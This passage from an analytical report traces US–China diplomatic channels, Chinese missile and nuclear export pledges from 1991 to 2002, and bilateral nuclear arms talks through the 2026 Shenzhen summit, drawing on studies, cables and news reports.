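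Suspensions by the United States had similarly modest results. General Chi Haotian, the PLA's chief of staff during the 1989 killings, defended the crackdown when he visited Washington as defence minister in 1996. Rumsfeld did better, because the PLA wanted the prestige of a visit from him. When he finally went in October 2005, he became the first foreigner to enter the headquarters of China's missile force, but its commander declined to set a date for a return visit. China kept its weapons in the South China Sea after the United States excluded it from the naval exercise.

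### The ambassadorial talks, 1955 to 1970

Washington and Beijing kept one channel open even when they had no diplomatic relations. Their ambassadors met 136 times between August 1955 and February 1970, first in Geneva and later in Warsaw. Freeman and McFarland report that the meetings may have been little more than "structured shouting matches" but are credited with reducing the risk of war at several important moments.

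One of those moments was probably June 1962. Beijing feared that Chiang Kai-shek, Taiwan's leader, was about to invade the mainland with American help, and it moved troops to the coast opposite Taiwan. In Warsaw, the American ambassador told his Chinese counterpart that Washington would not support an attack. Like Milley's call in 2020, this gave Chinese leaders a reassurance they wanted to hear. President Kennedy also said publicly a few days later that the United States opposed the use of force in the area, so the private message may not have been the only thing that calmed the scare.

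The ambassadors reached only one formal agreement, in September 1955, on letting civilians return home. They made no progress on Taiwan, where the Americans wanted China to renounce force and the Chinese wanted American forces to leave.

Quarrels also interrupted the talks. They lapsed for about nine months from December 1957, after Washington proposed replacing its ambassador with a lower-ranking diplomat and Beijing refused. They resumed in September 1958, three weeks after China began shelling islands held by Taiwan. Beijing called off a meeting planned for May 1970 after American troops entered Cambodia, and the ambassadors never met again. By then the two governments could pass messages through Pakistan, and those messages led to Henry Kissinger's secret visit to Beijing in July 1971.

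The talks probably lasted because they were quiet and because ending them would have left the two governments with almost no direct contact. Modern defence talks are easier to give up because they attract publicity and each government knows it can still reach the other through an embassy.

### The national security adviser and Wang Yi

The most useful channel during the break of 2022 to 2024 was between Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, the Chinese Communist Party's top foreign policy official. They met in Vienna in May 2023, three months after the balloon affair, while Beijing was still refusing high-level military talks. The two governments announced the meeting only after it ended. Sullivan and Wang met again in Malta in September and in Washington in October, and these meetings helped prepare the November summit.

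Wang sat on the party's Politburo and, unlike a Chinese defence minister, could speak with authority about the whole relationship, including Taiwan. Beijing could therefore discuss its main grievances before agreeing to anything on military safety. Because the talks were secret, neither side had to explain beforehand why it was talking to a rival.

Sullivan and Wang could explain policy and arrange for other channels to reopen. They were less suited to emergencies, since their longer conversations took weeks to set up and neither commanded ships or aircraft. The channel also depended on who held the jobs. Sullivan left office in January 2025, and that May Trump gave the post to Marco Rubio, who was already secretary of state.

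Freeman and McFarland suggest appointing a non-partisan coordinator for China who would stay on when presidents change. The coordinator would know the Chinese officials and the history of earlier talks. But Chinese leaders might doubt that a career official spoke for the president, and in a crisis they would need to be sure of that more than anything else.

### Retired officers and scholars

Unofficial talks are harder to suspend because neither government has to admit that it is taking part. The best-known military example, once called the Sanya Dialogue, brings together retired American and Chinese generals and admirals. Its members can raise concerns that serving officers would need permission to mention, and some can still pass messages to the people who replaced them. Unofficial contacts carried such messages in autumn 2020, when Beijing feared an American attack.

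Unofficial channels can also create false impressions. One American told Scobell and colleagues that before Pelosi's trip, former American officials had told Chinese contacts that Biden could have spoken to Pelosi directly. This person feared the remark had encouraged Beijing to think pressure could stop the visit. A former official may sound authoritative while giving only a personal opinion, and the listener may have no good way to check. This mattered less in 2020 because the Pentagon followed up with its own calls.

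Scholars can also examine a crisis afterwards, when officials would rather defend their actions. The study of Pelosi's visit was a joint project of the United States Institute of Peace, which Congress founded and funded, and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, which is affiliated with the Chinese government. The two teams agreed on a timeline, interviewed people in their own countries and exchanged findings.

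In 2025 the Trump administration dismissed most of the American institute's staff and cut back the Wilson Center, another research institution that Congress funded. Freeman and McFarland, who both used to work at the institute, argue that such bodies had a special legitimacy in China because they were independent but close to the American government. Private think tanks still hold talks and crisis simulations with Chinese experts. There is no publicly known case of a warning that failed to get through because of the cuts, but their effect may not be visible until someone in Beijing next needs an American who can get a message to the Pentagon.

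## Missile and nuclear export pledges, 1991 to 2002

Negotiations over exports changed Chinese policy more than any of the military talks did. Between 1991 and 2002 the United States pressed China to stop helping other countries build missiles and nuclear weapons. American negotiators could offer trade and summits or threaten sanctions, which officers discussing safety at sea could not. China made several promises, kept some, and broke or evaded others. Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, reconstructed the bargaining from documents and interviews with officials in both countries.

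### What China was selling

China gave Pakistan a great deal of help with its first nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, the Pakistani weapons scientist A. Q. Khan said that in 1982 China supplied the design of a weapon it had already tested, enough weapons-grade uranium for two bombs, and 15 tons of uranium gas. By the early 1990s China was also selling nuclear equipment to Iran.

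China's missile exports grew out of a shortage of money in its defence industry. In the 1980s Beijing cut its spending on weapons and told defence factories to earn their own income. One state aerospace institute designed the M-9, with a range of 600 kilometres, purely for export, and another designed the M-11, with a range of about 300 kilometres. A trading company run by the PLA sold Saudi Arabia some 30 older missiles with a range of 2,650 kilometres, reportedly for about $3 billion. By mid-1988 Syria had made a down payment on M-9s, and Pakistan soon wanted M-11s.

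Chinese officials usually denied a sale and later promised restraint without admitting the sale. In 1987 Iran hit an American-flagged tanker with a Chinese-made Silkworm missile. An American diplomat showed the Chinese foreign minister satellite photographs of Silkworms being loaded at a Chinese port, but the minister still denied the sale. In March 1988 he said China had taken "strict measures" to keep such missiles from reaching Iran, and Washington lifted the light sanctions it had imposed.

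American officials wanted China to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement that the United States and six allies announced in 1987. Its members restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Chinese officials objected that China had no part in writing the rules. They also argued that strike aircraft, which the United States sold widely, could deliver a nuclear weapon more effectively than a missile. In 1991 China's president, Yang Shangkun, complained of a double standard, quoting a proverb that magistrates may set fires while ordinary people may not even light lamps.

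### The missile assurances of 1991 and 1992

In mid-1990 American intelligence detected that China had sent Pakistan an M-11 training missile and a launcher. On 27 May 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced sanctions on two Chinese companies and also blocked new satellite exports and sales of fast computers. The penalty was narrow, since the computer sales it held up were worth about $30 million. Two days later Bush renewed China's normal trade terms, which many in Congress wanted to make conditional on better behaviour.

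Washington's main inducement was a visit by James Baker, the secretary of state, in November 1991. It was the first public trip to Beijing by a senior American official since the killings of June 1989. Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, wanted better relations with Washington to help revive his economic reforms. Baker was about to leave without a deal when the two sides agreed on wording.

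The two sides then described the promise differently. Baker announced that China "intended to adhere" to the missile regime's guidelines and parameters, and that these covered the M-9 and M-11 missiles. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said that China "may consider observing" them. Bush had to ask the Chinese premier, Li Peng, for a letter confirming the promise. It arrived in February 1992, and Washington lifted the sanctions that month.

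China cancelled the sale of M-9 missiles to Syria after signing a contract and taking money, which is good evidence of restraint. It also seems to have held back the M-11s for most of 1992, but its promise on those was weaker than Baker told Congress. He later wrote that the Chinese had refused to say they "will observe" the guidelines and insisted on "intends to observe". He also conceded in interviews that the promise probably did not cover the M-11.

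The M-11's makers advertised a range of 290 kilometres with an 800-kilogram warhead, so Chinese officials said it was under the 300-kilometre limit. American officials answered that a missile flies farther with a lighter load. With a 500-kilogram warhead, the M-11 could fly more than 300 kilometres.

### F-16s, new sanctions and the 1994 statement

In September 1992 Bush, who was behind in the polls, agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters worth $5.8 billion. Beijing thought the sale violated the 1982 communiqué on arms sales. Medeiros found that from then on, Chinese officials tied their missile exports to American arms sales to Taiwan. Some argued that if Washington could read the communiqué loosely, Beijing could read its missile promise the same way.

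In December 1992 the American press reported that M-11 missiles had begun to reach Pakistan. The timing suggests retaliation for the F-16 sale, but Pakistan had ordered the missiles before that sale, so Beijing may simply have stopped holding them back.

A mistake by American intelligence made matters worse. In July 1993 the CIA believed that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. President Jiang Zemin personally assured the American ambassador that it was not. American warships and aircraft followed the ship anyway, and it spent about three weeks at sea before inspectors from three countries searched it in Saudi Arabia. They found none of the chemicals, and Washington did not apologise. Some Chinese officials had privately believed the American intelligence over their own government's investigation. After the search they were less ready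 to trust American accusations, and most of Washington's later complaints about exports also rested on secret intelligence.

In August 1993 the Clinton administration again imposed sanctions over the M-11. *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Kan 1996) reports that both the 1991 and 1993 findings concerned missile components. The new sanctions stopped exports of American satellites that Chinese companies wanted to launch, and lifting the sanctions was the main inducement for a deal.

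In a joint statement on 4 October 1994, China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles inherently capable of carrying 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The word "inherently" settled the argument about the M-11 in Washington's favour, because the pledge covered any missile with that capability, whatever its advertised warhead.

The statement dealt with complete missiles. The missile regime also has an annex of controlled parts and materials, and American officials disagreed on whether China had accepted it. The State Department said in a 1996 fact sheet that China had, but a Senate committee reported in 2000 that the department had told Congress it had not. Meanwhile, Chinese companies continued to sell missile parts and production technology to Pakistan and Iran.

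### Ring magnets and the May 1996 pledge

In late 1995 a subsidiary of China's state nuclear corporation sold about 5,000 ring magnets to a Pakistani laboratory at Kahuta. The magnets fit into the bearings of gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Kahuta produced uranium for weapons and was not under *safeguards*, the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections to check that nuclear material stays in civilian use. No international control list named the magnets themselves.

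The sale became public in early 1996. American law might have required the president to cancel $10 billion in loan guarantees for American companies doing business in China if the Chinese government had "wilfully aided or abetted" Pakistan's bomb programme. The State Department approved no such loans for three months while it investigated. The Chinese Foreign Ministry publicly denied the sale, but its officials said privately that they had not known about it. Officials at the nuclear corporation admitted the sale.

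On 11 May 1996 China stated that it "does not provide assistance to unsafeguarded nuclear facilities". It confirmed privately that this covered ring magnets, and it agreed to regular consultations on export controls. Washington said it had no evidence that China's central government had approved the ring magnet sale, and imposed no sanctions. The deal gave Washington a clearer promise than before without requiring a public admission from Beijing.

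The pledge did not end Chinese help for Pakistan's weapons programme. In a report on the second half of 1996, the CIA director still called China the programme's "principal supplier". But the affair embarrassed China's leaders, because a state company had caused a diplomatic crisis without the Foreign Ministry knowing. Chinese officials spent much of the next year and a half writing export rules.

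### The 1997 undertaking on Iran

Washington wanted China to end all nuclear cooperation with Iran, including civilian projects under safeguards. China had no legal duty to do so. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which China had joined in March 1992, allows civilian nuclear trade with members in good standing, as Iran then was. China had already dropped plans to supply Iran with a research reactor in 1992, shortly before a close vote in Congress on China's trade terms, and had suspended the sale of two power reactors in 1995.

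The main inducement was a nuclear cooperation agreement that the two governments had signed in 1985 but never put into effect. It would let American companies sell reactors to China. The Clinton administration set four conditions:

- an end to help for Pakistan's unsafeguarded and weapons-related nuclear work;
- Chinese membership of an international export-control group;
- effective Chinese controls on nuclear and dual-use exports, meaning goods with both civilian and weapons uses;
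- sharp limits on nuclear cooperation with Iran.

China met the first three largely on paper by mid-1998. In September 1997 it published its first nuclear export regulations, which required licences, set penalties and used the same control list as the main group of nuclear exporters. In October it joined the Zangger Committee, a smaller group that agrees on which nuclear exports should require safeguards. In June 1998 it issued rules for dual-use nuclear goods.

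Iran was the hardest issue. When Jiang visited Washington in October 1997, his foreign minister promised the Americans in writing that China would start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran. China would finish two small projects but cancel two power reactors and the project that worried American officials most, a plant for converting uranium into a form suitable for enrichment.

Jiang wanted a successful summit more than he wanted American reactors. China's nuclear industry was already struggling to combine French, Canadian and Russian designs, and by 2002 it had not bought a single American reactor under the agreement. Some Chinese military and defence-industry officials thought Jiang had conceded too much. Of all the export pledges, this one is the most likely to have produced restraint, because China gave up contracts that it wanted and considered legal.

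An early test came in January 1998, when American intelligence intercepted talks about selling Iran hundreds of tons of a chemical used in uranium conversion. Washington told Beijing, which investigated and stopped the deal. Stanley Roth, an American assistant secretary of state, told Congress that regular contacts had made this possible.

The later record is less clear. Medeiros writes that CIA reports confirmed China's compliance through 2001, but the Congressional Research Service notes that in February 2001 the CIA dropped an earlier statement that the pledge appeared to be holding. In 2003 the CIA director warned that Chinese "firms" might be backing away from the pledge. China did not revive the large projects it had cancelled, although Iran later completed a conversion plant without China.

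### Why China signed the test ban

On 24 September 1996 China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. Gill and Medeiros write in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China’s Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* that it was one of three major arms-control treaties China signed in the 1990s after having "previously lambasted" them for years. The signature is puzzling because China had a small arsenal and had carried out far fewer tests than the United States, so a ban would preserve the American lead in knowledge about warheads.

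One explanation is that China had finished the tests it needed most. It kept testing during the negotiations, despite foreign protests and a cut in Japanese aid, and held its last announced test on 29 July 1996, the day before it began a moratorium. By then its scientists had probably completed smaller warheads for a new generation of missiles.

Johnston, the scholar of Chinese crisis management, has given more weight to China's concern for its reputation as a reason for signing. Most developing countries wanted the treaty, and China had long presented itself as their champion. It received no obvious reward for signing, and some of its weapons specialists disliked the limits. A third possibility is that Beijing hoped to stop India from testing and the United States from developing new kinds of warheads.

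The timing supports the first explanation, but a government that cared only about its warheads could have paused testing without signing and kept its options open. Concern for China's reputation probably led it to sign once a test ban would do less harm to its warhead program. China also won some protection against intrusive inspections, since 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council would have to approve each one.

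Dozens of countries negotiated the treaty in Geneva, so China's signature is weak evidence of what American pressure or bilateral talks could achieve. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, which the US Senate rejected in 1999. China has announced no nuclear test since 1996, although American officials have suspected it of conducting very small ones in secret.

### The missile pledge of 2000 and the rules of 2002

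The Clinton administration did not formally conclude until 2000 that Chinese organisations had sent complete M-11 missiles to Pakistan. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* explains that several American laws require sanctions for such transfers. A president who wanted to keep relations with China steady therefore had a reason to delay an official finding.

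In November 2000 Washington waived the sanctions in return for a new promise. China said it had no intention of helping any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. This went further than the 1994 statement, because help with development includes parts and expertise. China also promised to publish missile export rules "as soon as possible".

*The Washington Times* reported that a Chinese company sent 12 shipments of missile components to Pakistan in the first months of 2001. That September the George W. Bush administration imposed sanctions on the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation and refused licences for satellite exports to China. Beijing published its missile export rules on 25 August 2002, two months before Jiang met Bush and 21 months after promising them "as soon as possible". The two governments used that phrase again in 2026 for their military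 memorandum.

The rules included a control list modelled on the missile regime's, so Chinese law now contained much of what Beijing had criticised since the late 1980s. China applied to join the regime in 2004, but the members did not admit it.

### Teaching and pressure

American diplomacy played a "significant and enduring role" in China's change of policy, according to *Medeiros, Evan*, the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of *Reluctant Restraint*, the book Medeiros published after the thesis. That diplomacy involved both teaching and coercion, which are difficult to separate.

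The case that teaching helped rests on how few export-control institutions China had at the start. In the 1980s the Foreign Ministry had no formal say over nuclear exports. China's nuclear regulator belonged to the corporation that sold the equipment, and senior officials carried separate business cards for the two jobs. The government separated the regulator from the corporation in 1998. Years of meetings with foreign experts had also produced a group of Chinese officials, scientists and officers who understood export controls. They could explain, for example, why a visit by a weapons scientist might count as assistance even if no equipment crossed a border.

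In 1991, American officials were alarmed to discover that China was building a reactor in Algeria. Chinese officials had given an American ambassador a copy of the contract in 1988, but his office had not passed the information on. After the dispute, the Chinese Foreign Ministry gained a role in reviewing nuclear contracts.

The argument that pressure produced these pledges rests on their timing. China made the missile promises of 1992, 1994 and 2000 when sanctions were in force or about to follow, and the 1996 nuclear pledge when sanctions were threatened. The 1997 promise came at a summit that Jiang badly wanted, and China issued the 2002 rules shortly before another. Learning by Chinese officials is unlikely to explain why so many of the pledges came just before deadlines.

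But sanctions did little when they replaced talks. After June 1989 Washington suspended high-level contacts and for months could not establish what China thought it had promised about missiles. Sanctions were more useful when American officials could say exactly what would end them and Chinese leaders had another reason to want better relations.

China changed its nuclear export policy much further than its missile export policy, although Washington bargained with Beijing over both in the same years and used sanctions and rewards in each case. Chinese officials had come to believe that the spread of nuclear weapons could endanger China, while many still regarded missiles as ordinary weapons and the missile regime as a Western club. American pressure could win a particular concession without agreement on the principle, as it did over Iran, but China built controls faster where its own officials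 saw a need for them.

Bargaining this way also led Chinese leaders to regard promises that exceeded their treaty duties as favours to Washington, which they could withdraw if relations soured. An American president who wanted China to keep its missile promises therefore had to consider how Beijing might react to the next arms sale to Taiwan.

### What stopped and what went on

| Export | What China ended or limited | What continued |
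|---|---|---|
| Complete missiles | The M-9 sale to Syria; by 2002, most exports of missiles above the regime's limits | Pakistan kept its M-11s |
| Missile parts and expertise | Unlicensed exports, under the 2002 rules | Supplies to Pakistan and Iran |
| Nuclear aid to Pakistan | Official help for unsafeguarded sites, under the 1996 pledge | Possible contacts with the weapons programme; power reactors under safeguards |
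| Nuclear aid to Iran | Two power reactors and a conversion plant | Sales of dual-use goods by Chinese companies |

The trade in parts became harder to control as private companies took over more of it. American intelligence reported that the Chinese suppliers still selling missile-related items to Pakistan in 2011 were "primarily private". The goods were often ordinary industrial products. In 2007 a company in Dalian supplied Iran's nuclear programme with graphite and special steel. In 2009 a Shanghai company ordered 108 Swiss-made pressure gauges for Iran through an agent in Taiwan. An export official could easily miss such an order because the gauges also have many civilian uses.

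Poor control over exporters doesn't explain all of the sales. In 2004 the head of American military intelligence said that Chinese suppliers had acted without their government's knowledge "in some cases", which implies that in others Beijing knew. Washington also complained for years about Karl Lee, a Chinese businessman whom it accused of repeatedly supplying Iran's missile programme. Beijing had stopped the 1998 chemical sale within weeks of learning the details, so it could act quickly when it wanted to.

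Some of the trade with Pakistan was also open and official. China joined the main group of nuclear exporters in 2004, then agreed to build more power reactors in Pakistan. American officials said this was inconsistent with the group's rules because Pakistan did not accept inspections at every one of its nuclear sites. China replied that the new reactors fell under an agreement it had made with Pakistan in 2003, before it joined the group.

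## Talks on nuclear weapons

China made most of its export promises when Washington had something to offer in return. In talks about the two countries' own nuclear weapons, each government has asked first for what the other is least willing to give. Since 1998 they have exchanged one pledge not to aim nuclear missiles at each other and held a few official meetings, but they have not agreed to any limits on their weapons.

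### What each side asks for

American officials want China to say how many nuclear weapons it has, how many it plans to build and when it might use them. They eventually want limits too. Chinese officials want both sides to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and want Washington to accept that China could always retaliate. They have long insisted that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China discusses limits.

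*No first use* is a promise to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. China made this promise in 1964, after its first nuclear test, and still says it applies "at any time and under any circumstances". The United States has never made it, and has told allies such as Japan and South Korea that it might use nuclear weapons to defend them even if the attacker had not used any. American officials also doubt that a government losing a war would keep such a promise. Kulacki's *Chickens Talking With Ducks* traces some of this doubt to American experience with the Soviet Union, which made the same promise in 1982. East German documents later showed that the Warsaw Pact had practised using nuclear weapons early in a war.

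Kulacki thinks China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first is sincere. A classified textbook for China's missile officers, written in the early 2000s, treats every Chinese nuclear strike as retaliation. This is good evidence of what officers were taught, but weaker evidence of what leaders would do. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese officials have privately reserved the right to respond with nuclear weapons to a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces, but finds little sign that Beijing has abandoned its no-first-use policy.

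Chinese analysts used to ask why the United States, with its far superior conventional forces, could not promise never to use nuclear weapons first, as a weaker China had. Since Kulacki recorded this complaint in 2011, China's conventional forces have grown much stronger, so Washington now has more reason to keep the option of first use.

*Mutual vulnerability* means that each country could still do terrible damage to the other after suffering a nuclear attack. If both accept this, neither has much reason to strike first. Chinese strategists worry that the United States might escape this vulnerability by combining a first strike with missile defences. The United States has 44 interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles. If it fires four at each incoming warhead and they work as planned, it can stop 11 warheads. If China had 100 warheads that could reach the United States, an American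 strike that destroyed 90% of them would leave ten, and the interceptors could stop them all. If China had 200, the same rate of loss would leave 20, and nine would get through.

Real interceptors are less reliable than that, but a cautious Chinese planner can't count on them to fail. In January 2025 President Trump also ordered a much larger missile defence system. China can protect its ability to retaliate by building more warheads, whether or not Washington says it accepts being vulnerable to that retaliation. American governments have avoided saying so, partly because allies might conclude that Washington would not risk its own cities to defend them.

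The demand for deep cuts is based on how much larger the American and Russian arsenals are than China's. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026. The United States and Russia together held almost 86 per cent of the world's total. Breaking Defense (2025) put the American total at 5,177 and the Russian at 5,459, including retired warheads waiting to be dismantled. China's arsenal is about an eighth the size of the American one. All figures for China are outside estimates because Beijing has never published the size of its arsenal.

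### The 1998 pledge and the 2008 round

In June 1998, during Bill Clinton's visit to Beijing, the two presidents announced that their countries would not aim strategic nuclear weapons at each other. Beijing had earlier wanted a joint promise of no first use, but settled for less. The pledge was mainly a sign of good relations and probably changed very little else. Neither side could check where the other's missiles were aimed, and crews can retarget a modern missile within minutes. China also kept its warheads apart from its missiles, so it gave up almost nothing by making the pledge.

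A proper dialogue took another ten years. In 2006 President George W. Bush and President Hu Jintao agreed that one was important, and in December 2007 the Pentagon formally proposed talks on nuclear programmes, policy and strategy, according to Pessin's *US Proposes Nuclear Dialogue With China*. The two defence establishments met in April 2008 for what became the only round of a dialogue meant for nuclear strategy alone. That June the two governments also discussed nuclear policy in a wider security dialogue, according to US Embassy Beijing's *cable 08BEIJING2281* (2008).

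According to The Washington Times' *China nuclear talks* (2008), Hu promised Bush in 2006 that the commander of China's missile force would lead a delegation to the United States. By September 2008 the commander had not come, and an American defence official was complaining that the Chinese had "stalled" for more than two years.

In 2009 Michèle Flournoy, the Pentagon's head of policy, asked for another round of talks. US Embassy Beijing's *cable 09BEIJING1826* (2009) summarises the reply from a Chinese general, Ma Xiaotian. He objected that a 2002 American review of nuclear policy had treated China as a possible target, and that the United States was selling arms to Taiwan. He also said Washington and Moscow should lead in cutting their arsenals. Chinese officials were still giving the last two reasons 15 years later.

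Li Bin, a Chinese arms-control scholar, offered a less political explanation in a 2011 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment. Li compared the missile force with China's nuclear weapons scientists and concluded that an organisation's attitude to such talks depends mainly on its expertise. Officers who have never discussed strategy with foreigners have good reason to fear saying the wrong thing. If Li is right, the officers needed practice, which the unofficial talks could provide.

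### The Track 1.5 series, 2004 to 2019

Those talks, the Beijing and Hawaii dialogues, began in 2004 and took place about twice a year. *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020) gives the fullest account of them. Santoro and Gromoll both took part in the talks, and a Pentagon agency funded their review, so they had some reason to judge the talks favorably.

They recall that the two sides spent four or five years just agreeing on what words meant. Chinese participants heard "deterrence" as something close to blackmail, and looked alarmed when Americans said they wanted to strengthen it. They also suspected that "strategic stability" was a polite name for stopping China's rise. In a separate project, experts from the two countries spent 18 months on a shared glossary and agreed on about 1,000 terms, according to Kulacki. They could not agree on "limited deterrence",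 a phrase some Americans used to suggest that China was preparing to fight a nuclear war. Some of the confusion arose within China, where the missile force used the word *weishe* for coercion and civilian arms-control experts used it for deterrence.

The series did give Americans information they could not easily get elsewhere. Officers from China's missile force stayed away at first, later sat silently along the back wall, and eventually joined the table and presented papers. From the late 2000s, Chinese participants began to disagree with each other in front of the Americans, and some disclosed that Beijing was debating a particular policy. Chinese participants learned more than the Americans did, but most of it was already in public American documents.

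The American organisers also wanted the series to lead to official talks, but it did not. After a cordial summit in 2013, many Chinese participants said they would recommend accepting the American offer, but Beijing kept refusing. The Chinese hosts failed to hold the Beijing meetings in 2018 and 2019, and sent less senior people to Hawaii. The American side suspended the series in 2019.

At the last meeting, many Chinese participants argued that nuclear talks should be protected from disputes over other issues. Five years later, their government suspended such talks because of arms sales to Taiwan.

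### The refusal of three-way talks in 2020

In 2020 the first Trump administration wanted China to join its negotiations with Russia on a successor to New START, the treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. China refused. When American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna that June, the American envoy, Marshall Billingslea, published a photograph of empty seats with Chinese flags in front of them. Fu Cong, a senior Chinese arms-control official, replied in July that China would gladly take part if the United States first reduced its arsenal to China's level.

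China's stated reason was that its arsenal was nowhere near the size of the other two (The Diplomat, *China US nuclear arms control talks a much needed first step*, 2023). That was true, and it made the American proposal hard to turn into a treaty. In 2020 the Pentagon estimated that China had warheads in the "low 200s". If China had joined New START on equal terms, it could have deployed about seven times as many warheads as it owned. A freeze at current numbers would have suited Washington much better, but it would have made China's inferiority permanent. Washington could have offered cuts of its own in exchange for a Chinese freeze, but it did not.

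### One meeting in Washington

On 6 November 2023 Mallory Stewart, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, met Sun Xiaobo, her counterpart at the Chinese foreign ministry. *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* (Kuramitsu, 2023) reports that it was the first such meeting in nearly five years. The State Department said it had stressed the need for Chinese nuclear transparency and practical steps to reduce risk. The Chinese ministry listed the topics as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, export controls, the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and security in outer space, but did not mention China's own arsenal.

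An American official said the next day, "I wouldn't say we learned anything new from them." The Chinese delegation was probably disappointed too. In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, Kulacki (2024) thinks the delegation was looking for a sign that Washington might stop treating China as a strategic competitor, and saw none.

The United States had given China several proposals for reducing risk. In January 2024 a White House official urged China to respond to them, according to AFP's *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). *China declines to meet with US on nuclear arms control* (Hammer, 2024) reported that the State Department said on 1 May that China had declined a second meeting and had sent no substantive reply.

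Beijing confirmed the suspension on 17 July. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, said American arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024). He said China would talk again if the United States respected its "core interests". The State Department answered that Beijing was undermining strategic stability and accused it of copying Russia, according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). Washington had itself broken off nuclear talks with Moscow on strategic stability for political reasons, after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

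The dates don't quite fit Lin's explanation. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four arms packages for Taiwan, worth $1.035 billion in all, that the US approved between the November meeting and the suspension. Washington approved two of them, worth $660 million together, in June, after China had already declined to meet. Only the earlier two, which were small, could have contributed to that refusal, though Congress had also provided $2 billion in military financing for Taiwan in April.

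Kulacki suggests that an unofficial meeting in Shanghai in early 2024 also contributed to the suspension of the talks. Hu Side, a former head of China's nuclear weapons laboratory, led the Chinese side. Its members said China would never use nuclear weapons first, even in a war over Taiwan, and was not trying to match the American arsenal. They disliked what they heard in return. One veteran of such meetings told Kulacki's organisation that he had "lost heart" and that the chance to avoid an arms race had gone. Officials in Beijing received a summary of the participants' views. Kulacki thinks the summary very likely influenced the decision, but this is an inference from the timing and the seniority of the people involved.

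### A missile test and 350 silos

Two months after confirming the suspension, China fired a DF-31B intercontinental missile from Hainan into the Pacific, its first such test over the open ocean since 1980. It told the United States, France and some other countries beforehand. Kristensen and colleagues call the notice surprising, and say China did not notify Japan or the Philippines, which are much closer to Hainan. The notice achieved most of what a formal launch-notification agreement, like the American-Soviet one of 1988, would have.

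The two governments took a few other small steps. In January 2022 they joined Britain, France and Russia in declaring that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 American and Chinese officials met quietly to discuss an American accusation that China had secretly carried out a small nuclear test on 22 June 2020. China denies having done so. The international monitoring body detected two small seismic events near the Chinese test site that day but could not tell what caused them.

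China's arsenal grew quickly over the same years.

| Year | Nuclear contacts | Estimated Chinese warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | China refuses three-way talks | Low 200s (Pentagon) |
| 2022 | Five-power statement on nuclear war | More than 400 (Pentagon) |
| 2023 | Official meeting in Washington | More than 500 (Pentagon) |
| 2024 | China suspends talks, then gives notice of a missile test | More than 600 (Pentagon) |
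| 2026 | Quiet contacts on testing; Shenzhen summit | About 620 in January (Kristensen and Korda) |

The Pentagon estimates that China's nuclear stockpile nearly tripled in four years. Growth has since slowed, but Beijing had suspended the talks by then, so they are unlikely to have caused the slowdown. None of the steps since 2020 limited what China could build.

Since March 2020 China has also built 320 silos for long-range missiles in three northern deserts, and has been adding 30 more elsewhere. Chinese planners must have chosen the sites and designs while the Track 1.5 series was still running, but the Chinese participants may not have known about them. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* reports that Tong Zhao, a specialist on China's nuclear policy, has written that many top Chinese officials and experts do not know about the strategy. If the participants did not know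 either, American officials could have attended every session and received honest answers to good questions without learning about the silos.

Zhao thinks China built up its nuclear forces largely because Beijing believed that looking weak was inviting American pressure. China could also have built many of the same silos to protect its ability to retaliate, because an attacker has to aim at every silo, even an empty one. Kristensen and colleagues could not confirm the Pentagon's claim that China has put missiles in more than 100 of the silos.

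American forecasts have been both too high and too low. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency predicted that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994, several times the actual number. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, argues that recent estimates have been too low, and quotes an American general who said China had "outpaced every previous estimate". The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Its last three reports omit its earlier forecast of 1,500 by 2035.

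### The Shenzhen summit

New START expired in February 2026, and nothing replaced it. American and Russian strategic forces no longer have agreed limits, and the two governments have stopped exchanging the official data on them that the treaty required. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* reports that Trump wanted a "new, improved and modernized" deal that would include China. Beijing could fairly answer that Washington was asking it to accept limits when the two largest nuclear powers had none.

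The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first summit of its kind. They issued a short declaration that repeated the 2022 wording on nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) confirms that they agreed on no steps to limit weapons or manage the risks. Most of the rest of the declaration concerned the United Nations, oil supplies and the International Criminal Court.

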